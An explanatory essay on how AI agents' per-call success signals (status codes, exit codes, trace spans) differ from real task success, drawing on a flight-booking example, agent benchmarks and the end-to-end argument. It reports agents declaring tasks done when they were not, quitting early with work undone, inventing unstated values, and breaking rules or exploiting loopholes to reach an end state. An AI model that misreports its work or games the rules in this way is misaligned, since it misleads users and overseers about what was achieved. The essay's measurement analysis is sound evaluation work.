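# Local execution success and situated task success in AI systems: what proxy measures show and what they miss

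## Two things "it worked" can mean

People who say that an AI system worked may mean *local execution success*, in which a component meets its own criterion for having worked, as when a database accepts a query, a program exits normally, or a language model finishes its answer. Or they may mean something broader, *situated task success*, in which the system achieves the purpose for which someone used it, in the actual circumstances and for the people concerned.

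Local execution success and situated task success usually go together, which is why engineers rely on success signals at all. When they differ, it matters that local success is much easier to observe. Every operation automatically produces a success signal, but finding out whether a user got what she needed may take a second look at a database, a phone call or a week's wait. So the people who run AI systems often work with proxy measures, which are easy to record and stand in for the quantity that matters. A count of error-free operations is among the easiest to get.

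### Agents, tool calls and traces

The difference shows most clearly in agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool call is a request to other software, such as a database or a booking service. The software returns data and usually a status code, a standard value showing how the operation ended (200 for a successful web request, 0 for a program that exits normally). The model only writes text. The code around it, called the harness, finds the tool calls in that text, runs them and feeds the results back, repeating this until the model stops or the harness hits a limit. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

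Engineers reconstruct a run from its trace, a record made up of spans, each of which records one timed step. In OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, part of the documentation of an open standard for such records, every span has a start, an end, the identifier of its trace and, below the top level, the identifier of a parent span, so the spans of a run form a tree. Each span also has a status. *Unset*, the default, means that the operation finished without an error, *Error* means that an error occurred, and *Ok* means that a developer explicitly marked the span as successful. By default, the status describes only the operation, although a developer could write code that sets *Ok* only after checking the result against what the user wanted.

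### Ana's flight

In a hypothetical case, Ana has a flight booked for Wednesday when a client asks to see her at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. She asks an agent to move her flight to Tuesday so that she can make the meeting, and to refund any difference in price. The agent searches for Tuesday flights with free seats, moves her booking to one that costs 50 euros less, refunds the 50 euros to her card, and e-mails her the new itinerary. Each of these four calls returns a success code, and the agent tells Ana that everything is arranged. But the new flight lands at 11 a.m., too late for the meeting.

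No software malfunctioned. The search service answered a query for Tuesday flights, and the booking service received a valid flight number and moved the booking. The arrival time mattered to Ana, but no component's success criterion included it.

Two predicates (statements that are true or false of whatever one puts into them) keep the senses apart:

- **L(s)**: step *s* met the criterion that its component applies for having worked.
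- **T(G, w₀, w₁, P)**: the change from the starting state *w₀* to the final state *w₁* achieves the purpose *G* for the people *P*.

In Ana's run L is true of all four steps and T is false.

L has a close relative in print. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) gives every tool call *u* an indicator, tsi(*u*). It is 1 if the tool exists among those on offer and the execution succeeds, and 0 otherwise, for instance when the model has made the tool up. The average over the set *U* of all calls is the tool use success rate:

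TUSR = (1/|U|) · Σ tsi(u)

Ana's run scores 4 out of 4, or 100%.

T requires more information, including the state at the moment of acting, because the refund due to Ana depends on what she paid before. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an invoice that an application has cleared for payment. If the vendor is added to a blocklist before the payment goes out, the old approval no longer fits the situation, although the call is unchanged. T requires the final state too, not just a description of it. Anthropic also uses a flight to make this point: the agent may write that it has booked one, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

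The trace is missing from this list of arguments. A flawless trace therefore settles T only with the help of some further fact about the world, and Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gave that dependence a formula. He separated the specification S, a condition at the interface where a machine meets its surroundings, from the requirement R, a condition in the surroundings themselves, which the customer wants to make true. A machine that meets S brings about R only if E also holds, where E describes how the surroundings behave whatever the machine does:

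E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S together. For Ana, S is that the booking service moves a booking to whichever flight the request names, and R is that she is in the meeting at nine. For R to follow from S, E would have to include the fact that the named flight lands well before nine. It lands at 11, so R fails even though S holds. Jackson had worse cases in mind, in which the hardware works correctly and the software meets its specification, but the result is a disaster.

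### Four combinations

Variants of Ana's run cover all four combinations of L and T. L applies to a single step, so the rows below show whether it held for every step.

| | **T true**: Ana makes the meeting and gets any refund due | **T false** |
|---|---|---|
| **L true of every step** | All calls succeed. The new flight lands at 7:40. | All calls succeed. The new flight lands at 11. |
| **L false of at least one step** | The change call reports a timeout, although the airline has moved the booking to the flight that lands at 7:40. The agent looks the booking up, finds the change and issues the refund. | The airline refuses the change because the flight is full. Ana keeps her Wednesday ticket. |

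The run that lands at 11 is a *silent failure*, one that produces no error signal. It is also a *false success*, because the agent reported the task as done when it was not.

A timeout can also hide a successful change. This problem gets less attention, but makers of network software know it well. According to the *Status Codes* reference for gRPC, a common framework that lets programs call one another, the code DEADLINE_EXCEEDED may come back even though the operation has completed, because the server's success message was late. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) described the resulting problem in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. A program that gets no answer cannot tell whether the other machine crashed or the acknowledgement was lost or delayed. If the program repeats a request that did arrive, the network cannot filter out the duplicate, because it looks like a new message.

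Ana's good outcome after the timeout was fragile, because T came out true only through the agent checking before it acted. If the agent had sent the change request again, she might have paid two change fees. If it had told her that the change had failed, she might have bought a second ticket elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues take a similar approach to a remote payment whose response goes missing. They class an outcome as indeterminate when the evidence does not establish everything that the operation changed, and they halt automatic continuation until it does. T is still either true or false, since the airline either moved the booking or did not. The uncertainty lies with whoever has to judge T from the signals.

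The same cell of the table also includes more ordinary runs, such as one in which a search fails and then succeeds on the second attempt. Such runs are why an error count is a poor measure of failure. By the formula above, the run with the timeout scores 80% (4 of 5 calls) and Ana makes her meeting, while the run that strands her until 11 scores 100%.

An older diagram from safety engineering resembles this table. In a 2016 slide deck, John Thomas drew two overlapping regions, one for scenarios that involve failures and one for unsafe scenarios. He wrote the names of established analysis methods beside the other regions, but put three question marks beside "unsafe but not unreliable", where harm occurs although no component has failed. A slide deck from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) pairs the same diagram with the example of a spacecraft whose software registered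 a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

### Steps and tasks are relative

Whether an event counts as a step or a task depends on whose work is being considered. If a developer asks a code generator to make a set of failing tests pass, the generator has done its task when they pass. For the team that needs usable software, the same test run is one step among many, and it can go perfectly while the product is still useless. Software engineers have long made this point about checking in general. Easterbrook (2010), in *The difference between verification and validation*, reprints an explanation he drafted in the 1990s for the NASA facility that checks the agency's software. He wrote that verification helps determine whether software is of high quality, but "will not ensure that the system is useful".

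For the same reason, Jackson treated the boundary between machine and surroundings as relative. To the developers of an operating system kernel (the innermost part, which shares out the hardware among programs), the kernel is the machine, and their requirements lie in its surroundings, which are the rest of the computer and the programs running on it. Someone who writes one of those programs would count the kernel and the hardware as part of the machine. Large engineering projects build this relative boundary into their procedures. Under NASA's systems engineering guidance, for example, each finished product goes either to the customer or to the next level up of the system, where it becomes a component.

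Saltzer and colleagues add that one must identify the ends of a system carefully, and give the example of a network that carries speech. In a live conversation, a slightly damaged packet of sound is better than a late one, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat the sentence. If the network instead stores the speech as a message for later, a short delay does no harm and accuracy matters more, since the recipient will have nobody to ask. Retransmitting a damaged packet therefore improves the stored message but disrupts the live conversation, even though the packets and the network are the same.

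Ana's case also has more than two levels. The harness runs a well-formed call, the booking service changes a record, the agent moves a flight, Ana attends a meeting, and her firm wins a contract. Each of these can be treated as a task in itself or as a step toward something larger. Without a limit, the agent's success would always depend on some later outcome. The phrase "the purpose for which someone used it" sets that limit. Ana used the agent to get to a meeting, not to win the contract, so the flight change has not failed if the client signs with a competitor.

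### Other names for the same line

*Local execution success* and *situated task success* are descriptive labels, and papers make the same distinction in other terms. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on office e-mail, states that "execution is not task completion". In robotics, *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "execution termination" from "semantic task completion". In its example, a robot that has to grasp a cup closes its gripper on empty air. The motion controller records a trajectory within tolerance, the observation matches the predictive model's forecast, and the planner's tool calls all return without error, but the cup is still on the table. *From Interaction to Capability* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, instructs its reviewing model that "task success is not a local-evidence label" and does not accept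 a draft, an attempt or the disappearance of a form as confirmation of success.

These terms overlap but are not exact synonyms. Zhang and colleagues compare an "approved outcome", the set of lasting changes that the approving party accepts, with the "execution outcome", the changes that actually occurred. If a database adds a notification that nobody approved, the two differ and the execution fails, even if the notification bothers no one. Here their standard is stricter than T. It can also be looser, because if Ana had approved the flight that lands at 11 without reading the arrival time, the outcome would match her approval but she would miss her meeting.

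The oldest pair of names is verification and validation. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm (1984) with summarizing verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" NASA ties verification to written requirements ("shall" statements that the product must meet) and validation to the intended purpose in the intended environment. Validation is close to T, but it applies to a product, usually before anyone depends on it, rather than to a single run. It is also based on the environment the designers intended, whereas T depends on the one the user was actually in.

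### Hard cases

The definition is easy to apply to Ana's request because she gave her reason. Many requests don't include one. The definition settles cases involving luck or later reversal, even though they look awkward. Cases involving unspoken intentions, half-finished work or rival purposes require a further decision about whose purpose counts and which parts of it.

**Success by luck.** Suppose the flight lands at 11, but the client has moved the meeting to noon. Ana attends, the refund is on her card, and T is true. T compares states with a purpose, so how the final state came about doesn't matter. *SCOUT* (2026), which uses a model to check the work of computer-operating agents, has the same rule: its judge checks whether the end result is what the instruction asked for, "regardless of how it got there or who did it". A single true T is therefore weak evidence of skill, but repeated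 attempts give stronger evidence. Anthropic describes a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts; at 75% per attempt, it falls to about 42% for three. An agent that succeeds only when clients change their plans would score low within a few attempts. Repetition doesn't expose *corrupt success*, in which the agent reaches the required end state by breaking rules that bind it, since an agent can break the same rule every time. T counts this as failure only if keeping the rules is part of the purpose.

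**Success that is undone later.** Suppose the agent picks the right flight, but the airline cancels it on Monday night. The definition needs a time at which to check the final state, and that time depends on the purpose. Ana's purpose falls due at nine on Tuesday, when T is false. A test suite cannot always wait that long. Anthropic defines the outcome of a test as the state of the environment at the end of the attempt, so the booking would count as a success. That rule is sensible for comparing agents, but it leaves out later events that matter to Ana. A false T does not mean that the agent was at fault. No agent could have foreseen the cancellation, just as none could have foreseen a taxi breaking down outside the airport. A measure of fault would have to include more than T, such as what the agent could have known when it acted.

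**Instruction against intention.** If Ana had written only "move my flight to Tuesday", a flight landing at 11 would satisfy her instruction exactly. T would still be false, because the definition refers to her purpose and she still wanted to make the meeting. Published evaluations differ on how much unspoken purpose an evaluator may read into a request. *FAMA* (2026) counts it as a failure when an agent processes a return although the customer implicitly wanted an exchange and the agent could have inferred this from the context. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) evaluates agents on what users leave unsaid. In some of its successful runs, the agent turns on captions and then checks a preview to see whether they appear. *SCOUT*, by contrast, forbids its judge to hold a run to requirements that the instruction never stated, or to invent a standard for a vague request such as "clean up".

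The two policies conflict less than they seem to. *FAMA* calls for an inference that the evidence supports, while *SCOUT* rules out standards that come only from the judge. The dispute is over cases in between, such as when Ana writes "Tuesday" and her calendar, which the agent can open, shows a meeting at nine. Someone has to decide whether the calendar is part of the request. If the missing requirement appears nowhere, whoever set the task is at fault. In an example Anthropic gives from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, a task requires a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for it at one particular path, so an agent can fail through no fault of its own. *AM-Bench* (2026) studies such gaps experimentally by making a task's goal, context or constraints ambiguous, or removing them, and records completion, compliance and success separately.

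**Partial success.** The agent may find the right flight and forget the refund. *FAMA* calls this "incomplete fulfillment" and attributes it to long exchanges in which an agent loses track of what it still has to do for the user. Ana asked for two things, so T, read strictly, is false. This reading treats a forgotten 50 euros the same as a missed meeting, which few users would accept. Singh and colleagues instead pass a run if it scores at least 0.5 and passes every check marked critical. Suppose Ana's task has two checks of equal weight, arrival before nine and refund paid, and only the arrival is critical. A run that gets her there on time without the refund scores 0.5 and passes. A run that gets the refund but lands her at 11 also scores 0.5, but it fails because it misses the critical check. These verdicts look right, but they depend on which check is marked critical. A traveller who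 was short of money and could join the meeting by video might have marked the refund as critical instead.

**Two parties with different purposes.** Suppose that Ana's fare does not allow changes and that the agent finds a loophole in the airline's policy. She gets her Tuesday flight, but the airline loses revenue the policy was meant to protect. Anthropic similarly reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a policy loophole in a flight-booking test, and so "failed" the evaluation as written although its solution was better for the user. T is defined for particular people, so it can be true for Ana and false for the airline without contradiction, but it doesn't determine whose purpose should take priority.

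Some evaluators postpone that choice by keeping separate scores. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) uses separate signals for completing the goal, keeping to policy and permissions, and safe task success. Separate scores show where the interests differ, but a business deciding whether to ship the agent, or whether to honour Ana's ticket, still has to rank them. It is better to do so before the run, because afterwards almost any result will suit someone's interests. Zhang and colleagues have the approving party fix the acceptable changes before execution, based on the task, the current state and the rules of the business. They also keep the agent from writing that list, because its work would then be checked only against its own standard.

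## Why successful steps can add up to a failed task

When nearly all of an agent's calls succeed and its tasks still fail, an obvious explanation is that small chances of error compound over many steps. If each of ten steps works 95% of the time, all ten will work in only about 60% of runs. If compounding were the whole explanation, engineers could close the gap between local and situated success by making each call more reliable.

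### Call errors are too rare to explain the gap

In September 2026, Singh and colleagues at Microsoft published figures that can be used to test this explanation. Their benchmark, EmailBench, has 206 scenarios in 16 categories, such as sorting messages into folders or finding a free slot and creating a meeting. The agent works in an invented mailbox of 65 messages with a linked calendar, contacts and to-do list. Eight model configurations each attempted every scenario once, with 46 tools and at most 15 rounds. For grading, 258 programmed checks inspect the final state or the text of the answer, and a language model scores runs against 211 written rubrics. Where a scenario has both, each counts for half the score.

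The best configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 1,170 calls, and 99.7% of them completed without an observed failure. It passed 69 scenarios, or 33.5%. The other seven configurations had call success rates of 92.1% to 99.7% and scenario pass rates of 20.9% to 29.6%.

Sonnet 4.5 averaged 5.68 calls per scenario. If call errors are independent of one another, the share of runs without a single failed call should be about

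0.997^5.68 ≈ 0.98

Failed calls could therefore have caused about 2% of runs to fail, but two thirds of the runs failed. If errors clustered in a few runs instead of occurring independently, as the estimate assumes, even fewer runs would contain one. More than one call in six would have to fail to reduce the share of runs without a failed call to 33.5%.

A second calculation shows how little a clean record is worth as evidence. Singh and colleagues count a run as clean if it contains at least one call and no observed failure. By that definition 94.7% of Sonnet 4.5's runs were clean, or 195 of 206. (Most of the difference from 98% comes from seven runs that failed without making any call.) Even if all 69 passes were clean runs, the pass rate among clean runs would be at most

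69 / 195 ≈ 35.4%

The pass rate among clean runs is at least 65/195, or 33.3%, because at least seven of the 11 runs that were not clean failed, leaving at most four passes outside the clean group. The pass rate across all runs is 33.5%, and knowing that a run was clean would change the estimate of its chance of passing by less than two percentage points. At least 126 of the 137 failed runs were clean.

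The benchmark has serious limits. The agents had no tools for boards, the staff directory or contact groups, and 30 scenarios concern a different user from the one whose mailbox was loaded. Such problems affect 54 scenarios in all. Oddly, Sonnet 4.5 passed 48.1% of those but only 28.3% of the rest. Lenient grading may be part of the reason, because the model judge alone grades far more of the affected scenarios (42.6% against 13.2%), though the two groups differ in other ways too.

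Message reads also always returned the original mailbox, so an agent that moved a message and listed the folder again could not see its own change. The model judge saw only a shortened trace, and Singh and colleagues did not compare its verdicts with those of human experts. Nearly half of the programmed checks look for a fixed piece of text, so they may reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Each scenario was run only once, so there is no estimate of how much results would vary between runs.

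So 33.5% is a rough figure, and it describes a model from 2025. The evidence that successful calls and task success differ is stronger. Successful calls would be a good guide to task success in this data only if the grading were wrong about most of the 126 tasks that failed even though every call succeeded. Attributing failures to missing tools would not remove the gap either, because a task that fails for lack of a tool while every call succeeds is an example of it.

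### How a clean run fails

In the cases below, the success codes are accurate, but the task fails because of something no component had to check. These cases differ from those in which a call returns a success code even though its operation failed.

An agent can perform a valid action on the wrong object, as happened with Ana's flight. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 1,000 cases of spatial judgment, planning and robot control. In one simulated household task, the agent had to clean a bar of soap and put it in the basin of a bathtub. The simulator lists the tub and its basin as separate objects, *Bathtub* and *BathtubBasin*. A DeepSeek model cleaned the soap but left it in *Bathtub*, meeting only one of the three goal conditions. The simulator did not reject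 the placement because putting soap in the tub is a valid action. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake at first, but then moved the soap to the basin and met all three conditions.

Wrong values of the right type are a common form of this problem. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, lists incorrect argument values among the recurring errors in tool use. It also describes a study in which models tended to invent plausible values for required details that users had left out, even though the models could have asked. A booking service can reject a date that doesn't exist, but it can't detect that a real date was guessed.

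A second possibility is that the agent omits a required step. This is especially hard to see in a trace because a missing step has no span or return code. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 1,050 generated tasks in seven simulated businesses. They grouped the tasks by length, measured as the number of tokens passing through tool calls in a successful reference run, from 64K for the shortest group to 1M for the longest. In one of the longest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a final answer after completing 11 of 81 required pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. When the harness prompted it to confirm, it submitted again, leaving 70 pages undone and nothing in the trace about them for an error monitor to detect.

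Other runs failed in the same way. Among the failed final answers that Liu and colleagues could measure in the longest group, 54.0% came from runs that had completed less than a quarter of their local goals and still had more than half of their tool allowance left. In the shortest group, the figure was 2.4%. Singh and colleagues report that in EmailBench, the configuration labelled GPT-5 failed 71 scenarios without making a single tool call. The tool use success rate for such a run is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. To notice missing actions, an engineer needs a separate list of what should have happened.

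Steps can also fail to fit together when one component finishes its work and reports success, but its output doesn't meet the next component's precondition. *DeepInsight* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated humanoid robot at XPENG Robotics. The robot had to find a visitor in a car showroom, greet them, ask what they needed, walk to the car they meant and present it with speech and gestures. A language model handled the reasoning and dialogue, separate skills handled navigation and gestures, and a low-level controller kept the body stable. The robot failed in 38 of 96 episodes.

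Li and colleagues place 11 of the 38 failures at the boundaries between these subsystems:

- In three, navigation reported success, but the robot's position, its view or the information it passed on did not suit the next step.
- In two, a skill reported success while the condition that the reasoning layer needed remained unmet.
- In three, navigation chose a correct route that the robot's legs could hardly follow.
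- In three, the planned gestures exceeded what the body controller could do.

Several of these episodes would have passed a test of navigation alone. The breakdown is approximate because a judge model gave each failure a single primary label and the team checked only a subset by hand. It also covers only one family of tasks, all in simulation. The other 27 failures, which were the majority, occurred inside a subsystem rather than at a boundary, and 16 of those were in navigation.

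Liu and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in software. In their social-media environment, the agent submits the results of supplied scripts to a later operation. The team matched 24,713 submissions to the output of a script that had run successfully, and the receiving operation rejected 3,387 (about 14%). Most rejections concerned either the earlier posts that a submission had to draw on or the current load on an audience. The scripts compute correctly from the inputs the agent selects, but they do not check whether those inputs are the right ones. The size of the problem depends heavily on the interface. In the factory environment, the receiving operation accepted 1,494 of 1,495 matched submissions.

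A clean run can also fail because the state changes between steps, as with the audience loads, which decay over time and accounted for 1,222 of the rejections. An input can be right when the agent reads it and wrong by the time the agent uses it, like the approved invoice whose vendor later appeared on a blocklist. Finished work can also become invalid. In some tasks in Liu and colleagues' documentation environment, amendments arrive after the agent has published its pages, and one amendment may invalidate a page and others that depend on it. The trace still shows, accurately, that each of those pages was published successfully.

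A robot's physical surroundings can change after a step succeeds. Huang and colleagues compared two models on the same sequence of instructions for a robot arm. Opus 5.5 finished in 18 rounds. DeepSeek's model took 37, partly because the block it was carrying dropped back to a height of about 2 cm and had to be retrieved before stacking could start. The model still finished within its limit of 40 rounds. If it had continued as though the block were still lifted, it would have tried to stack a block it was no longer holding.

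Finally, an action may do what the agent asked but also have other effects. In one EmailBench scenario described by Singh and colleagues, the agent had to sort an inbox into folders in a set order. It sorted some messages, listed the inbox again, created a second set of the same three folders and kept reading until it reached the limit of 15 rounds, after 29 calls. All six programmed checks passed because they tested specified conditions rather than the whole workflow. The run failed only the model judge's completeness rubric. The frozen mailbox may have misled the agent, since listing the inbox would not have shown the messages it had already moved.

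Physical side effects are harder to undo. Li and colleagues report that the showroom robot avoided contact violations with objects in the scene in 82.3% of episodes, so it had at least one violation in about 17 of the 96. A robot can knock into something on the way and still reach the right car and give a good presentation. Checks on the requested object will miss such effects, and finding them requires comparing more of the scene before and after the task.

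These mechanisms often occur together. A missed step leaves a precondition unmet, and a side effect of one action changes the state that another relies on. They still need different remedies. Better argument checks may catch a wrong object, but they don't help with a step that the agent never attempts.

### When meeting every local goal is enough

Data from Liu and colleagues show that local success can be evidence of task success, although the EmailBench results might suggest otherwise. For each task, they defined local goals, such as a repaired device or an accepted page, and checked at the end how many were met. They separately checked whether the whole task had succeeded. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded as a whole, among those that met at least a given share of their local goals.

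| Task length (tokens in the reference run) | At least 75% of local goals met | At least 90% met | All met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 88.6 | 95.3 | 99.7 |
| 128K | 79.7 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| 256K | 75.0 | 87.3 | 100.0 |
| 512K | 74.5 | 83.1 | 100.0 |
| 1M | 62.2 | 71.6 | 96.3 |

Of the 5,250 runs, 2,435 met every local goal, and all but 11 of those (99.5%) succeeded as a whole. By comparison, at most 35.4% of Sonnet 4.5's clean runs in EmailBench succeeded.

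The difference comes from what the local criteria require. In EmailBench, the local criterion is that a call completed without an observed failure, which is compatible with almost any outcome for the user. In the field-maintenance environment of Liu and colleagues, a device counts as complete only if it is back in working order and passes current tests. That is already a statement about the result. Jackson's formula can express the contrast if the local goals *g₁* to *gₙ* take the place of his specification:

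E, g₁, g₂, …, gₙ ⊢ R

The requirement R follows from the local goals and the facts E about the surroundings only if together they leave out nothing that R depends on. The more of the task the goals cover, the closer meeting all of them comes to achieving the task.

This agreement is partly true by definition, because Liu and colleagues count a task as successful only if the run meets every local goal. A run that meets them all can still fail, because each environment adds further requirements. Nine of the 11 runs that failed this way were in field maintenance, all in the longest tasks. There, the agent must also restore services, account for shared resources and close the isolations (sections cut off so that work can proceed). The other two were in the finance environment, which also requires a review and publication of the accounts as a whole.

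Meeting most of a task's goals is much weaker evidence of success than meeting all of them, as the middle column of the table shows. In the longest finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of its local goals on average but completed none of the 30 tasks. One faulty source can make a set of accounts as unusable as an unfinished set. The gap between average goals met and tasks completed grows with task length, because a longer task has more goals to miss and each missed goal lowers the average less.

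An agent can also meet individual goals without meeting them all together. Albayaydh and colleagues cite TravelPlanner, a 2024 test in which agents plan trips under many constraints. GPT-4 met individual constraints far more often than it met all of them in one plan, which it did for 0.6% of the trips. Later systems reached about 65% with the help of formal verifiers. A list of goals for such a task has to include combined requirements, such as keeping the total cost of the hotel and flights within the budget.

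In practice, somebody has to write the list. Liu and colleagues had a program that built each task from known pieces and could attach a completion check to each piece. An ordinary user sends one sentence and has no such program. The strong link in the table is therefore evidence that good local goals can work under conditions that most deployed agents lack.

### Recovering from errors

Runs in which a model got its code to run after an execution error also usually failed in Huang and colleagues' experiment on CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot arm must carry out five instructions in a row. The models write short control programs, and an execution error means that a program failed to run. Ten models attempted ten sequences each, and 65 of the 100 episodes contained an execution error. In 62 of those 65, the model later produced code that ran without an error, but it finished the sequence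 in only three of the 62.

A syntax error message helps a model repair its program but doesn't show whether the gripper is holding the block. In a separate test, one model brought the gripper to within 2.8 mm of its target position above a sphere, but four later checks showed that it had not grasped the sphere, which had moved from its starting place.

Of the 30 error-free episodes for which Huang and colleagues had adequate records, 24 also failed. Eleven of those achieved none of the five goals and 13 achieved some. The other six episodes finished, a clearly better rate than the three in 65 for episodes with errors, so an execution error in CALVIN is a bad sign. The error may not cause the failure, because models that write faulty code may also be worse at controlling the arm, but it does use up one of a limited number of rounds.

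Errors matter less when the agent has a chance to correct them. In one of Liu and colleagues' longest logistics tasks, Grok 4.6 completed all 256 bookings even though 170 of its 3,571 tool attempts returned errors. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first error would have flagged this run but passed the agent that stopped after 11 pages.

### The end-to-end argument

Network designers met a version of this problem decades before language models. The main example in the 1984 paper by Saltzer, Reed and Clark is moving a file from computer A's disk to computer B's without damage. A program on A reads the file and passes it to the network software, the network carries it in packets, and a program on B writes it to disk. The disk may return bad data, a program may garble the data while copying it, memory may have a temporary fault, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either computer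 may crash halfway.

Suppose the designers make the network extremely reliable by adding a checksum to each packet, a short number computed from its contents that lets the receiver detect changes. This protects the data only while it is in the network. If A's memory corrupts a byte before the network software computes the checksum, the damaged packet gets a valid checksum and the receiver accepts it. The file transfer program therefore needs its own check, however reliable the network is. After writing the file, B reads it back from disk, computes a checksum for the whole file and sends it to A. A compares this with the checksum of the original and repeats the transfer if they differ. This check catches damage from any of the sources above.

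Saltzer, Reed and Clark also report a real case from MIT, where gateways joined a group of local networks and each hop between them had its own packet checksum. Programmers assumed that these checksums made transmission reliable. But one gateway had a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million while copying data between internal buffers, where no checksum applied. The data passed the checksum on every hop, yet over time the fault damaged many source files of an operating system, and the owners had to repair them by comparing them with old printed listings.

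The paper generalizes from such cases that some functions, including reliable transfer, can be implemented completely and correctly only with the knowledge of the application at the endpoints. A partial version at a lower level of the system may improve performance, but it cannot replace the check at the endpoints. The paper applies the same reasoning to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, sent the sender an acknowledgement when a message reached the destination computer. But an application usually needs confirmation that the receiving application acted on the message, and only the receiving application can provide it.

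For an agent, the endpoint is even further out, with the user. As in Ana's case, the booking service can confirm that the change was made but not whether it served its purpose, so checking that requires information from outside the service.

The main reply is that checks at lower layers are still useful, and Saltzer, Reed and Clark accept part of it. Suppose a network loses one packet in a hundred and a program can only resend whole files. A file of 100 packets arrives complete 37% of the time (0.99^100), so the program needs about three attempts on average. A file of 1,000 packets arrives complete about once in 23,000 attempts. If the network resends lost packets itself, the endpoint check is still just as necessary, but it fails rarely enough that sending the longer file becomes practical.

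Agents benefit from early checks in a similar way. In the data from Liu and colleagues, when an operation rejects a faulty submission, the agent is notified and can try again. Agents later met 88.7% of the goals that had first failed such a check in the shortest tasks, and 74.1% in the longest. If the first check had come at the end, they would have had to find and redo the faulty piece after building other work on it.

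Local checks also help locate faults, which an endpoint check alone does badly. The showroom robot's overall success rate of 60.4% doesn't show where it went wrong, so Li and colleagues scored 14 criteria along the way. The robot recognized the type of task in 94.8% of episodes, chose the right car in 74.0% and reached a suitable position beside it in 70.8%. Success required meeting all 14 criteria, so the 28 episodes in which the robot never reached that position make up most of the 38 failures.

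If the 14 criteria failed independently, multiplying their success rates would predict that about 10% of episodes succeed, far below the actual 60.4%. Failures evidently cluster, as expected when a robot that never finds the visitor also misses later criteria. An engineer therefore needs the order of events to tell the first fault from its consequences. Most of the criteria test effects, such as the robot's final distance from the car. Relying on navigation's own success report would have led an engineer to look for the fault elsewhere in the episodes where it reported an arrival that was no use to the next step.

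The file transfer is easier to check and to retry than most agent tasks. Comparing two checksums shows quickly and exactly whether the copy matches the original, and a failed transfer can start again because copying a file twice does no harm. But an agent that repeats a refund may pay it twice, and it cannot unsend an e-mail. A check at the end comes too late to prevent damage from an irreversible action, so some checking against the user's purpose has to happen before the agent acts.

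## Status codes and return values

The success codes in the failures described so far were accurate, but a code can also mislead about the operation it reports on. A service may return success after ignoring part of a request, and a request may time out even though the service carried it out. How much an engineer can conclude from a code depends on who sets it, when they set it, and how it is defined.

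### Five common signals

Two of the signals below come from open standards for agents. Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call tools and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to hand tasks to other agents.

| Signal | Who sets it | When | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP 200 | The web server, or a cache or gateway in front of it | Before sending the body of the response | The request succeeded |
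| Exit code 0 | The program that ran | As it ends | The program ended without reporting a failure |
| Finish reason: normal end | The software that serves the model | When the model stops writing | The model ended its answer itself |
| MCP: *isError* is false | The server that offers the tool | When it returns the result | The server reports no error in the call |
| A2A: *TASK_STATE_COMPLETED* | The agent that did the work | When it closes the task | The task has finished successfully |

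In the HTTP standard, 200 means that the request succeeded, but developers decide what has to happen before their server sends it. The server sends the status before the body, so if it fails partway through a long response, it can no longer change the 200 to an error. The standard provides another code, 202, for requests that the server has accepted but not finished processing, but a developer can still have the server queue a refund and return 200. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, note that cloud monitoring treats a service that returns 200 as healthy, although the code "is not correctness evidence".

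A program's author decides which outcomes return an exit code other than 0. The Unix search tool grep returns 0 if it finds a matching line, 1 if it finds none, and a higher number if it runs into an error. A harness that treats every number other than 0 as a failure will report a failure when a search correctly finds nothing. A harness can also miss a real failure. When a shell script passes data through a chain of programs, the exit code by default comes from the last program, so the chain can return 0 even if an earlier program failed.

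Model providers name their finish reasons differently, but they commonly distinguish a normal end, a request for a tool call, and an answer that hit its limit of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Monitoring for the token limit helps identify answers that were cut off. A normal end means only that the model produced the marker that closes its turn, which it can also do after falsely stating that it has booked a flight.

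The current MCP specification is dated 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) describes it as the largest revision since the protocol's launch. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) separates two kinds of failure. If an agent names a tool that doesn't exist or sends a malformed request, the server returns a protocol error. If the request is well formed but the tool can't carry it out, the server returns an ordinary result with *isError* set to true and an explanation, such as that a departure date must be in the future. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, an accepted change to the standard, has servers report faulty arguments in the result so that the model can read what was wrong and correct itself.

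In the specification's own example, the result that rejects the departure date also has the result type "complete", because the server isn't waiting for further input. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers, defines a tool error as "a successful JSON-RPC result" with the flag set (JSON-RPC is the message format). A monitor that checks only the message layer will therefore count a refused booking as a success. According to the guide, the model never sees a protocol error, but the specification permits the agent's software to pass one on, so an engineer can't assume that the model will see these errors or that it won't.

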